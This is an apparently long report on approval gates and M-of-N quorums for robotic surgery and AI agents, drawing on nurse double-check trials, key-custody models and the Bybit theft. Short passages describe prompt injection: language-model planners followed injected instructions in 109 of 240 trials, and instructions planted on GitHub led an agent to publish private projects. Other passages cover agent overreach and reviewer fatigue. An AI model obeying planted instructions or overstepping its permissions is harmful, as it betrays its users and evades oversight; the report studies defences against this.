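The team may want to change the limits after signing. In *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms*, a robot can lower its own privileges without the operator's signature. To take a role with more permissions, it needs the operator's countersignature and must stay within bounds the operator set beforehand. Some roles, such as delivering medication in a hospital, always need an individual decision.

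A single operator countersigns each increase, so the rule does not require an M-of-N quorum of people. The only quorum is among the robots that acknowledge reductions, which stops a faulty robot from inventing a reduction.

The same principle would let any single approver lower an arming window's maximum power, shrink its region or bring its expiry forward. Raising the maximum from 15 to 20 watts would take two new signatures. If the surgeon has already chosen a burn that exceeds a newly lowered maximum, the gate should refuse it and show the new limit rather than silently reduce the power, since 5 watts might fail to seal a vessel that needed 15.

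### Tests of the approval gate

Limits signed in advance are useful only if they hold when the planner goes wrong. Chepuri and Srivastava tested this with two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, as planners. They inserted instructions that conflicted with the signed task, and the planners followed them in 109 of 240 trials. The gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. The researchers call the results preliminary, and the trials involved no physical robot.

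Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested the approval step in simulation. A robot requested medium- and high-risk actions in a space it shared with people, and the program decided at random whether each request had human approval. A component called the human override interface held back requests that lacked approval. No unapproved high-risk request went ahead with the interface in place, compared with 34.2 percent without it. The revised version of the paper changes the 34.2 percent to 100 percent, so the figure probably reflects the design of the simulation more than anything about robots.

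Randomly generated approvals can show that a gate blocks requests marked "unapproved", but not whether a surgeon would have read the request, noticed that the region included the duct, or answered in time. The test therefore doesn't measure how much harm human approval prevents or whether two approvers are better than one. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test human judgement and leave it to a future user study.

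### Limits that are too broad

The gate enforces careless limits as strictly as careful ones. If the approvers outlined everything beneath the liver instead of just the gallbladder bed, the gate would allow burns beside structures they had never considered. They would also have a reason to outline a larger region than necessary, because every refusal delays the operation.

Ganesan describes a 2025 case in which someone planted instructions in a public discussion on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An AI agent read them, opened its user's private projects and published their contents. It could do this because a single access token covered every project the user could reach.

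*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports more direct evidence against approving limits in advance. In this preregistered experiment, some participants wrote permission rules for a software agent beforehand, while others approved its actions as they arose. In the initial sample, the rule-writers blocked a share of the agent's overreaching actions that was 25.0 percentage points lower (95 percent confidence interval, 9.8 to 40.2). Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, but the researchers found a similar result after recruiting more participants.

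The rule-writers were also more lenient during the task, approving 66.8 percent of the overreaching actions the agent asked them to permit, compared with 40.3 percent among people who had written no rules. This analysis was exploratory. The difference may arise because people who have already written rules assume the dangerous cases are covered.

The experiment involved software agents and rules that users wrote for themselves, whereas surgeons would fill in numerical limits on a form and a second person would check them. The result still undermines the assumption that people are stricter when they decide ahead of time. A hospital should set upper limits that the approvers can't exceed, and the form should have no option for "anywhere". Chepuri and Srivastava suggest highlighting permissions that create physical risk and asking for clarification before anyone signs an ambiguous request. For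 the arming window, the approver's screen could show the shortest distance between the region's edge and the duct.

### Small steps that add up

If approvers may raise the power by up to 5 watts at a time, three increases would take it from 15 to 30 watts, even though nobody had considered doubling it. The swarm protocol prevents this by measuring every increase from a fixed baseline. With a baseline of 15 watts and a bound of 5 watts above it, the gate accepts 20 and refuses 25, however many steps the robot takes to get there. Lowering the power first doesn't raise the limit, because the gate still compares the new value with 15.

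The swarm researchers simulated 7,500 attempts to exceed the bounds through repeated small increases, and another 7,500 that first lowered a robot's permissions and then raised them. The full protocol accepted none of these attempts, while a version that checked the operator's signature but not the distance from the baseline accepted them all. The researchers acknowledge that this outcome follows from the design, but it illustrates why requiring a valid signature on every step doesn't limit the total change.

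Haklidir proposes a measure of how far a robot's permissions have drifted from the original consent:

$$\text{scope creep} = 1 - \frac{|C \cap S_0|}{|C|}.$$

The set $S_0$ contains the actions, places and times that the person originally allowed, and $C$ contains those the robot now treats as allowed. If two of the ten members of $C$ are outside $S_0$, the score is 0.2. The score would rise if the treatment region grew, but it would stay at 0 if the robot made nine permitted burns on the same spot, because each burn belongs to the original set.

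The 300-joule total has a similar gap, since it counts nine burns on one spot the same as nine burns spread across the gallbladder bed. The arming window therefore needs a local limit, for example 60 joules within 5 millimetres of any point in one minute, and the whole operation needs its own total. Otherwise three windows in a row would allow 900 joules, with each pair of signatures covering only 300. The swarm protocol has the same weakness, because the operator can set a new baseline and the paper doesn't address misuse of that power.

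A larger allowance means fewer interruptions but more activity without a new decision. In the swarm simulation, the operator could issue an allowance in advance to cover later increases. With allowances of 0.5, 1 and 2 units, 40, 71 and 87 percent of requests, respectively, needed no live response from the operator. The fixed bounds applied throughout, and when the allowance ran out, the robot had to wait for the operator. In the arming window, the energy total is itself a safety limit, so the current has to stay off once the team has used up that total.

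### Conditions that change after signing

The gate has to keep measuring the distance between the forceps and the duct throughout the five-minute window, including during each burn. One check just before release isn't enough, because the surgeon may then pull the gallbladder sideways and draw the duct towards the forceps.

Qin and colleagues simulated changes of this kind while a robot was acting. When the software checked actions only before they started, every unsafe action continued. With monitoring during the action, 22.2 percent continued. The monitor detected 61.3 percent of violations overall, but the researchers chose its detection probabilities, so these figures don't predict how well a surgical camera would track a duct.

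In the first version of the paper, the monitor detected people coming too close in only 24.2 percent of cases, mainly because the software used this signal only in settings labelled as shared with people. A hospital could make the same mistake by choosing a policy that turned off duct tracking, even though the signed limits still referred to the duct.

The measurements can also be old or wrong. The swarm software accepts sensor readings with outdated timestamps, which its developers list as a known gap. Chepuri and Srivastava note that if a robot's location system reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, a correct check can approve an action in the wrong place. An arming window should pause when the latest image is more than a fraction of a second old. Pausing would not help if the image were current but the software had labelled the wrong structure as the duct.

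A shorter window leaves less time for conditions to change but requires more signatures. If separating the gallbladder takes 20 minutes, five-minute windows require at least four rounds of signatures, or four minutes of the operators' combined time at the rate assumed above. One-minute windows would require 20 rounds and 20 minutes. Cancelling the window when conditions change takes less of their time, but it works only if the sensors detect the change or someone in the room notices it.

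## Do more approvers catch more mistakes?

A second signature prevents a wrong burn only if the second approver notices an error the first one missed. If the planner labels the bile duct as a vessel and both surgeons accept the label, the gate receives two valid signatures and releases the current. The chance of this depends on how often each surgeon misses a bad request and how often both miss the same ones.

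### How shared mistakes weaken a quorum

Suppose each approver wrongly approves 20 percent of bad requests. If one person's mistake makes the other's no more likely, two required approvers both miss $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, or 4 percent. But approvers in the same operating theatre often look at the same picture and have similar training, so their mistakes tend to coincide. The correlation $\rho$ measures this, from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for two people who always miss the same requests. If each misses a share $q$, the share that both miss is

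$$q^2 + \rho\, q(1-q).$$

With $q = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this gives $0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12$, or 12 percent. With $\rho = 1$, it gives 20 percent, the same as with one approver.

A larger pool of approvers can weaken error detection. Under a 2-of-3 rule where all three people vote and a refusal doesn't block the action, a bad request passes if at least two of them miss the problem:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104.$$

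If each person independently misses the problem in 20 percent of dangerous requests, requiring approval from any two of three people lets through 10.4 percent of those requests. Requiring two particular people to agree lets through only 4 percent, because a correct refusal from either one stops the request. If any of the three people can veto the request, as in *counter-sign*, it gets through only when all three miss the problem, which happens 0.8 percent of the time.

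Each person who can veto a bad request can also block a good one. The table assumes that each approver wrongly refuses 5 percent of good requests, independently of the others. For the column with correlation 0.5, it assumes that the approvers all make the same decision on half of the bad requests and judge the other half independently.

| Rule | Bad requests approved, independent mistakes | Bad requests approved, correlation 0.5 | Good requests refused |
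|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 4% | 12% | 9.8% |
| 2-of-3, no veto | 10.4% | 15.2% | 0.7% |
| 2-of-3, any refusal blocks | 0.8% | 10.4% | 14.3% |

The last row applies only if the gate waits for all three votes. If it releases the current at the second approval, the third person's veto comes too late, and the figures are the same as for 2-of-2. When mistakes are correlated, waiting for the third vote lowers the share of bad requests approved only from 12 to 10.4 percent, and raises wrongful refusals from 9.8 to 14.3 percent.

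Most requests are presumably good, so wrongful refusals would be much more common than prevented injuries. If 10 of 1,000 requests are bad, a single approver lets 2 of them through and refuses about 50 good ones. Requiring two approvers with a correlation of 0.5 lets 1.2 through and refuses about 97. The second approver prevents 0.8 bad actions but adds about 47 refusals of good requests, which could be worthwhile for cutting the cystic duct but not for moving the camera.

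A refusal is also much less useful if the planner can resubmit the request. If a bad request has a 4 percent chance of passing each time, ten independent attempts give it a 34 percent chance of passing at least once. The gate should therefore show the approvers any earlier refusal for the same place, along with the reason.

These calculations assume that people check as carefully together as they do alone. If each approver relaxed because someone else was also checking, and missed 35 percent of bad requests instead of 20 percent, two approvers with a correlation of 0.5 would together let through about 24 percent, more than one careful person would.

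### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it, and researchers have tested whether the second check catches more errors. In a randomised simulation trial published in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs to give medicines with planted errors. For some sets of medicines one nurse checked alone, and for others both nurses checked separately. Single checks found 66.3 percent of the errors and independent double checks found 77.7 percent. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 11 percent higher with two nurses (95 percent confidence interval, 1 to 21 percent). The second check added about five minutes per set.

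The formula above roughly estimates how much the nurses' mistakes overlapped. A nurse working alone missed 33.7 percent of the errors. If two such nurses made mistakes independently, they would both miss 11.4 percent of the errors, but the actual pairs missed 22.3 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. The calculation can't separate shared blind spots from reduced effort, so some of the extra misses may have come from reduced effort.

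Experience made a large difference. Nurses with at least five years of practice found 63.2 percent of errors alone and 82.5 percent with an independent double check. Less experienced nurses found 73.0 percent alone and 67.0 percent in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. They did worse as the first of two checkers than when they checked alone. Psychologists call this social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task.

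Westbrook (2026), who led the trial, uses it in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* to argue against mandatory double-checking, writing that nurses were 10 percent less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs. This figure appears to describe each nurse's own performance, because the pairs found more errors overall than single nurses did. In a quorum, the first approver may become less careful, but the patient's safety depends on whether anyone notices the mistake.

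Nurses on ordinary wards rarely check independently. In an earlier study, Westbrook and other researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children in a Sydney hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses, but the nurses did one for only 36. For more than nine in ten of the 3,563, one nurse told the other something about the medicine before the check, such as its name. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without (adjusted odds ratio 0.89; 95 percent confidence interval, 0.65 to 1.21). This is good evidence that the usual second check achieves little, but the study can't show whether independent checks would work on a ward.

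Double checks that nurses chose to make had better results. For medicines where the policy made a second check optional, nurses made 29 errors per 100 doses with one and 37 without (adjusted odds ratio 0.71; 95 percent confidence interval, 0.54 to 0.95). Nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure, since less experienced nurses asked more often. The study didn't assign the checks at random, so other differences may explain the result. The result still suggests that a surgeon should be able to request a second approval even when the policy doesn't require one.

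Catching mistakes may be harder still in urgent work. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that staff made before the double check and could still have corrected, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but didn't recognise it as wrong.

Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses in a simulation. Seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 2 of the 22 pairs told to use a single check. The difference is large, but with so few pairs it could be chance. Even with double-checking, two-thirds of the pairs missed the error, perhaps because noticing it took more than comparing a label with an order. Similarly, the approvers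 of a burn can easily confirm that a request for 15 watts is within the policy's limit, but recognising a mislabelled duct requires judgement.

The wider literature is weak. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review, found 13 studies. Only one of the three good-quality studies showed a significant association with fewer errors, and none of the 13 measured harm to patients. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, or one fewer error for about every 1,160 doses. Nurses in the Sydney study spent 6.4 minutes on each second check, so preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two settings, and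 many errors do no harm.

Some hospitals are now trying fewer checks. Westbrook reports that an American children's intensive care unit dropped mandatory double checks for high-risk medicines. Researchers found no increase in errors, length of stay or in-hospital deaths over 40 months and 4,417 patients, although a rare serious error could be hard to detect in a group of that size. NIHR (2025), Britain's public funder of health research, describes a five-year British programme that began in January 2025 and is due to include a trial of safe single-checking across groups of wards.

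Staff often skip or shorten the second check. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of 14 publications, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the reasons included interruptions, high workload, crowded medication rooms, having no second nurse available, and some nurses' belief that the check was unnecessary. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians, participants performed a median of only one of the seven items in the double check, so a signature would have shown that a check took place but very little about what it covered.

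### Surgical checklists and automation bias

Surgical teams already share some safety checks. Using the World Health Organization's checklist, they pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. In a 2009 study of about 7,700 patients at eight hospitals in eight countries, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent after the hospitals introduced the checklist, and complications fell from 11 to 7 percent. The changes were much smaller in a 2014 study of more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, which could be chance, and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent.

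Both studies compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements could have affected the results. The hospitals also differed in how well their staff used the checklist. Neither study isolates the effect of a second person, because a checklist also reminds the team of steps and prompts them to talk. The main lesson of checklists for a quorum may be about the wording of the approval screen. In a simulation of bedside checks on chemotherapy, adding an explicit instruction to check the patient's identity raised detection of identity errors by 65 percentage points. A specific question such as "Is the common bile duct outside the jaws?" is probably a better prompt than "Approve this action?"

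People judging a robot's proposal are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine that is usually right even when other evidence contradicts it. Around 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flight tasks. The crews were as likely as the individuals to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss events that the automation failed to report. If two surgeons both rely on the planner's label, their mistakes are correlated even if they never speak to each other.

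### Approving what AI agents do

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people approved 40 percent of a software agent's overreaching actions. Each person saw only 18 requests in the simulated day, so a flood of prompts can't be the whole explanation. Everyone worked alone, so the experiment doesn't show what a second approver would have caught. By the formula, two people who each missed 40 percent of overreaching actions would both miss 16 percent if their mistakes were independent, and 28 percent if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5.

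People who get more approval requests may stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, lets whatever code is in that file run. The researchers collected only cases where something went wrong, so these figures don't measure how often approval fails.

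Developers of AI agents have reached similar conclusions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that, in a United States government consultation, Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a central weakness. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that only higher-impact or more uncertain actions should go to a human. The paper also describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers tiring reviewers out or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

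*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the reviewer's attention as a limited resource and concludes that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make a system less safe. The model was applied to scored data, and no human reviewers took part. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an approver who reads all 30 burn requests in a surgical operation catches 60 percent of the bad ones. Suppose software instead sends the approver only the five requests it rates riskiest. If those five include 80 percent of the bad requests and the approver catches 90 percent of those, the approver catches $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72$ percent of all the bad requests. If the five include only 60 percent of the bad requests, the approver catches 54 percent, which is worse than reading all 30.

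*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. The same caution applies to a hospital considering whether to automate requests that surgeons nearly always approve. A log with 500 approvals and no refusals could mean that the planner is excellent or that nobody is reading the requests.

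### A quorum of AI validators

One response to tired reviewers is to replace them with AI models. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) does this for changes to cloud systems, such as deleting backups or opening a firewall. An AI agent proposes a change, and two to seven other models, called validators, vote on it. Riskier changes require more validators. Each validator has a role, such as security auditor or database administrator, and sees only the information that role may read. It signs its vote, its reasons, and hashes of the proposal and the evidence. A separate gate then checks the signatures and whether the votes satisfy the voting rule.

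The rule gives more weight to validators with a good record, and validators in certain roles can veto a change if they are confident enough. It also limits how correlated the validators' mistakes may be. He and Yu estimate those correlations from 100 practice cases with known answers.

A test of the system used 400 other invented scenarios, of which 250 were safe, 120 were unsafe and 30 were ambiguous. The ambiguous scenarios didn't count towards the main results. The safe and unsafe scenarios each ran five times.

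| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed software rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model, reviewing its own plan | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several validators using the same model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full system | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Full system without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Full system with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The full system approved an unsafe change in about 2 of 600 trials. Several copies of one model did no better than the proposing model alone, as the formula predicts when mistakes coincide. As expected, the veto led to far fewer unsafe approvals and slightly more wrongful refusals. In a separate simulation, He and Yu varied the correlation between validators' mistakes, and the full system's unsafe approvals rose from 0.1 percent at a correlation of 0 to 8.4 percent at a correlation of 1.

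The drop from 18.5 to 0.3 percent overstates the benefit of adding voters. The single reviewer was judging its own plan, so the comparison combines the effects of outside review and of having several reviewers. The validators that shared a model all used a compact one, while the full system also had access to larger models. The practice and test cases came from the same collection of templates, and live systems would probably produce more unexpected cases. The two researchers also checked the labels themselves.

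The experiment also provides little evidence about human approvers, because none took part. Human review appears only as an assumed delay with a median of 12 minutes. Each validator starts afresh for every request, so it can't get tired or grow used to approving. It works in isolation, so it can't copy a colleague's vote or hesitate to contradict a senior surgeon. The nurses in Sydney almost never achieved these conditions. None of the scenarios involved a robot or a patient.

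### Making the checks independent

Giving human approvers separate information is probably the most useful change. In the bile duct example, the supervisor could first see the camera image without the planner's label and mark where the duct is. The gate would compare that mark with the planner's map and block the burn if the two were more than a set distance apart. The supervisor would then have to look for the duct instead of accepting a label. But if blood covers the lens, both approvers still have the same poor view. A second source of information, such as a fluorescent dye that makes the bile ducts glow under special light, would help more than a second person at the same screen. Separate keys alone don't protect against an attacker who controls the display.

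Giving approvers different roles helps only if their checks overlap on the critical question. Suppose the surgeon judges the anatomy, the assistant checks the instrument and the supervisor checks the power. All three sign, but only the surgeon has looked for the duct, so the chance of missing it is still 20 percent. At least two approvers should look for the duct, ideally with different training or different views.

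Each approver should also record a decision and a short reason before seeing anyone else's vote. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation, and an assistant who sees the surgeon's approval may feel the same pressure. The coordinating service can hide the votes until all of them have arrived. This conflicts with policies that require approvals in a fixed order, because the second person knows that the first one approved. A hospital that wants both could collect the judgements separately and ask for the ordered signatures afterwards, though this takes longer.

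Writing a reason takes several seconds, so this procedure suits cutting the cystic duct or approving an arming window, but not cauterizing a bleeding vessel. It also works only if requests are few and the automatic checks have already dealt with the settings. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could undo an action, which would help approvers decide which requests need the most attention.

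A hospital can measure whether its approvers are independent by giving them bad requests in a simulator. If two surgeons each miss 20 of 100 bad requests, and 12 of those are the same, the correlation between their misses is 0.5. A hundred requests give only a rough estimate, and people may be more alert in a test than at the end of a long operation. Still, if both surgeons almost always miss the same requests, replacing one of them with someone who has a different view of the patient would help more than adding a third who shares theirs.

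## Are several keys safer than one?

Under a 2-of-3 rule, a thief who has the operating surgeon's smart card and code still needs a second key. But the surgical team also needs a second approver with a working key to use the instrument.

### Stolen keys and absent approvers

Let $p$ be the chance that an attacker controls a given key during an operation, and assume that stealing one key doesn't make it easier to steal another. The attacker needs at least $M$ of the $N$ keys, so the chance of success is

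$$P_{\text{attack}} = \sum_{k=M}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k},$$

where $\binom{N}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ keys out of $N$. If each approver is available with probability $a$, independently of the others, the chance that enough of them can sign has the same form:

$$P_{\text{available}} = \sum_{k=M}^{N} \binom{N}{k} a^k (1-a)^{N-k}.$$

The table assumes that $p$ is 1 percent and $a$ is 95 percent. Both figures are illustrative.

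| Rule | Attacker has enough keys | Enough approvers available |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1% | 95% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.01% | 90.3% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.03% | 99.3% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0001% | 85.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.001% | 99.9% |

A 2-of-3 rule does better than a single key in both columns. The 2-of-2 rule is three times as secure as 2-of-3, but it fails almost one time in ten because it has no spare approver. The 3-of-5 rule has better figures than 2-of-3, but few operating theatres could spare five people to approve burns.

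The availability column overstates the quorum's advantage in surgery, because the operating surgeon is always there. If the surgeon is certain to be available and each of the other two is available 95 percent of the time, a 2-of-3 rule works in $1 - 0.05^2 = 99.75$ percent of cases, slightly less often than a rule that needs only the surgeon. Operators also count as available only if they can sign in time. If each of the three had a 70 percent chance of answering within ten seconds, a 2-of-3 quorum would fail in about 22 percent of urgent cases and a 3-of-3 quorum in about 66 percent.

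*Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020), a paper on storing bitcoin, describes the same trade-off in terms of the number of keys. An M-of-N scheme still works if the owners lose up to $N-M$ keys, and it stays secure if up to $M-1$ keys leak. A 2-of-3 rule therefore tolerates one lost key and one leaked key, while a 3-of-3 rule tolerates two leaked keys but no lost ones.

Even experts can lose a key. Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, describes how the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the academic society for cryptography, had to void its 2025 election. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the results. The society required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude, and then one trustee irretrievably lost his. For the rerun, the society required only two of the three parts. These keys decrypted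 votes instead of signing actions, but a rule that requires every operator's signature would also block an action if one operator lost a key.

*Asynchronous Authentication* (2023) calculates that when each key has a 1 percent chance of being lost and a 1 percent chance of leaking, the best rule is to require a simple majority of the keys, such as 2-of-3 or 3-of-5. With three such keys, a 2-of-3 rule fails through theft or loss about 0.06 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for 1-of-3 or 3-of-3.

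The best rule changes if some keys have different weaknesses. For keys that never leak but have a 30 percent chance of loss, the paper recommends accepting any one of them in place of the majority. That suits a wallet with one owner, but in surgery it would let one person act alone. In a more useful result, adding two keys that are never lost but have a 30 percent chance of leaking cut the failure probability by about a factor of ten. A switch on the operating theatre wall has a similar weakness, because many people can reach it, but requiring someone to turn it on would still hinder a distant attacker who had stolen two approvers' keys.

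Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, put a price on both kinds of failure. Let $V$ be the value of the money, $u$ the chance that the owner has enough keys and $q$ the chance that a thief does. If the owner doesn't have enough keys, the money is lost. If both have enough, Ray and Saraswathi assume an even chance that the thief gets it. The expected loss is then

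$$V(1-u) + \tfrac{1}{2}Vuq.$$

They write the threshold as a fraction, $\tau = M/N$, and assume that both chances fall as it rises, with $u = 1 - \alpha\tau^2/2$ and $q = 1 - \beta\tau^2/2$. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives the best threshold:

$$\tau^* = \sqrt{\frac{\beta-\alpha}{\alpha\beta}}.$$

For the plotted values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2.5$, the result is 0.77, close to 3-of-4. Locking the keys in a safe raises $\beta$, and the best threshold rises with it. In this model, each extra signature then does more to stop a thief but burdens the owner only as much as before.

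The model is too coarse to base a hospital's policy on. It treats 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as equivalent because the fractions are equal, but with a 1 percent risk per key, the binomial formula gives a probability of a successful attack about 2,000 times lower for 4-of-6. It also counts a lockout as a total loss, like a theft, although a surgeon who can't get approval can usually pick up an ordinary instrument.

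A hospital could instead compare the harms. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 lowers the chance of a successful attack by about 0.03 percentage points and raises the chance of a blocked request by 13.5 points. Even if every attacker with enough keys caused a burn, the change would be worthwhile only if a malicious burn were more than about 460 times as harmful as a blocked request.

### One fault that defeats every key

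These calculations assume that an attacker has to steal each key separately, but a single fault can defeat several approvers or keys at once, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, the approvers' screens might all get their text from the same hacked computer, or someone with one administrator's password might be able to reset all their codes. Identical smart cards can also share a defect. In 2017, Estonia suspended the certificates of about 760,000 identity cards because a flaw in the chips made it feasible to compute the private keys.

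If such a fault has probability $c$ and gives the attacker every approval, the total risk is

$$P_{\text{total}} = c + (1-c)P_{\text{attack}}.$$

With $c$ at 0.1 percent, the 2-of-3 rule gives $0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.000298 \approx 0.0013$, or 0.13 percent. The common cause accounts for about 77 percent of that.

| Rule | Separate thefts only | With a 0.1% common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1% | 1.10% |
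| 2-of-2 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |

Adding signatures cannot bring the total below the common-cause risk of 0.1 percent. Requiring all three approvers instead of 2-of-3 lowers the total only from 0.13 to 0.10 percent, but raises the share of blocked requests from 0.7 to 14.3 percent. Halving the common-cause risk and keeping 2-of-3 would lower the total to 0.08 percent without blocking any more requests. Once a hospital has a 2-of-3 rule, it should therefore work on separating the approvers' equipment instead of adding approvers.

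A single fault can also make every approver unavailable at once. If a network fault does this 1 percent of the time, it blocks more requests than individual approvers' absences do under a 2-of-3 rule.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves stole about 1.5 billion dollars in digital currency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. The wallet that held the money required several signatures. According to S&P Global (2025), senior Bybit staff who acted as signers had approved every transfer to the attackers.

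The signatures were valid, but the signers had not intended to approve what they signed. Bybit (2025) states that the attackers deceived them using the credentials of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet software. Two outside firms found no sign of a break-in to Bybit's own systems. These findings are preliminary and reported by Bybit, which had an interest in blaming a supplier, though Bybit notes that Safe also acknowledged the compromise.

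The signers had separate hardware devices that could have revealed the deception. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, cites an analyst at Chainalysis, which helped investigate, as saying that the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on the devices. The transaction changed the wallet's rules and gave the attackers control of it, according to the National University of Singapore's FinTech Lab.

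This is the term $c$ in the formula above. The attackers didn't need to steal any of the signers' keys, and a fourth or fifth signer who trusted the same screen would probably have approved too. The theft shows that a common-cause failure can defeat a quorum at a company with a great deal to lose. We can't tell from one theft how often this happens, and nobody knows how many thefts the signature requirement had prevented.

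The surgical equivalent would be a compromised computer that shows all three approvers "coagulate at 15 watts for 2 seconds" but sends them a change to the hospital's policy to sign. If the policy could be changed this way, two hurried signatures might turn a 2-of-3 rule into a 1-of-3 rule for every later burn.

### A quorum test with robot software

In *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, Qin and three co-authors tested a quorum rule for software packages that give robots new skills. A gate on the robot's computer checked each package's signatures against a list of trusted publishers. The researchers ran five kinds of attack 1,000 times each under 1-of-1, 2-of-3 and 3-of-3 rules, for 15,000 trials in all.

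| Attack | What the attacker had | Blocked under each of the three rules |
|---|---|---|
| Package from an unknown publisher | A key that the robot had never trusted | 100% |
| Altered package | A genuine signature on the original package | 100% |
| Forged signature | No trusted private key | 100% |
| Package from a removed publisher | A key that the robot no longer trusted | 100% |
| Old version with a known weakness | A genuine signature on the old version | 97.6% |

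The three rules had identical results because the attacker never held a private key that the robot still trusted. One signature check is enough to stop a stranger or a forger. Measuring the benefit of a quorum would require a test in which the attacker has one trusted key. The 1-of-1 gate would then accept a malicious package every time, and the 2-of-3 gate would refuse it. With two stolen keys, the attacker would get past the 2-of-3 gate as well.

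A third signature also can't fix a bug in the gate, as the old versions that got through show. In a separate run with one signature, the failures came from a bug in how the software compared version names.

The paper argues mathematically that requiring several signatures helps protect against one compromised publisher. The attacker would still have to forge the remaining signatures, and the paper calculates the chance of this by multiplying together the chances of forging each one. This assumes the forgeries are independent, but all the signatures use Ed25519 and the same checking software, so a flaw that let someone forge one would probably let them forge the others.

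The signature record grew from 457 bytes with one signature to 1,200 bytes with three, and checking time increased 2.46-fold under the 3-of-3 rule. Neither increase would matter for a single burn.

The test was about installing software, which differs from approving an action. Publishers can inspect a package for days before signing it, while surgeons may have seconds to judge a burn. A package also stays on the robot and may run thousands of times. A hospital could sensibly require several signatures for both, but a signature on the planner's software wouldn't show that anyone had approved burning tissue near a particular patient's bile duct.

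The researchers also consider, without testing, how requiring several signatures would have affected two real attacks. In 2024, someone who had contributed to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, for about two years put a back door into it. A 2-of-3 rule would have required that person to steal another signer's key or persuade another signer to approve the release. The researchers stress that the other signers would have had to inspect the code. In 2020, attackers broke into the system that SolarWinds, a software company, used to build its products. About 18,000 customers received the altered updates, which carried the company's genuine signature. If three SolarWinds employees had signed that system's output, they would probably have signed the altered software. The researchers instead suggest signatures from SolarWinds, an outside party that checks the build, and the customer.

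### Separate devices and displays

To avoid a failure like Bybit's, each approver should keep their key on a device that shows the request on its own screen before signing it. Security engineers call such a screen a trusted display. It needs simple software that neither the planner nor the coordinating service can change.

A trusted display works only if people read it. Bybit's signers had hardware devices, so buying better equipment is not enough. The screen should begin with the kind of request, in large type, and policy changes should look nothing like burns. For a burn, the screen could then show the power, the duration and the place. An approver who has to scroll through 20 fields during an operation will probably stop at the first few. If the device can't interpret part of a request, it should refuse to sign.

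Ganesan proposes sending each high-risk request to the approver's own phone or security key, separate from the computer that runs the AI agent, so someone who controls that computer can't produce the approval. But the phone receives only a summary of the action from authentication software on that computer, whereas the surgical approver's device receives the full request. Ganesan also doesn't claim to protect against someone with administrator control of a developer's machine.

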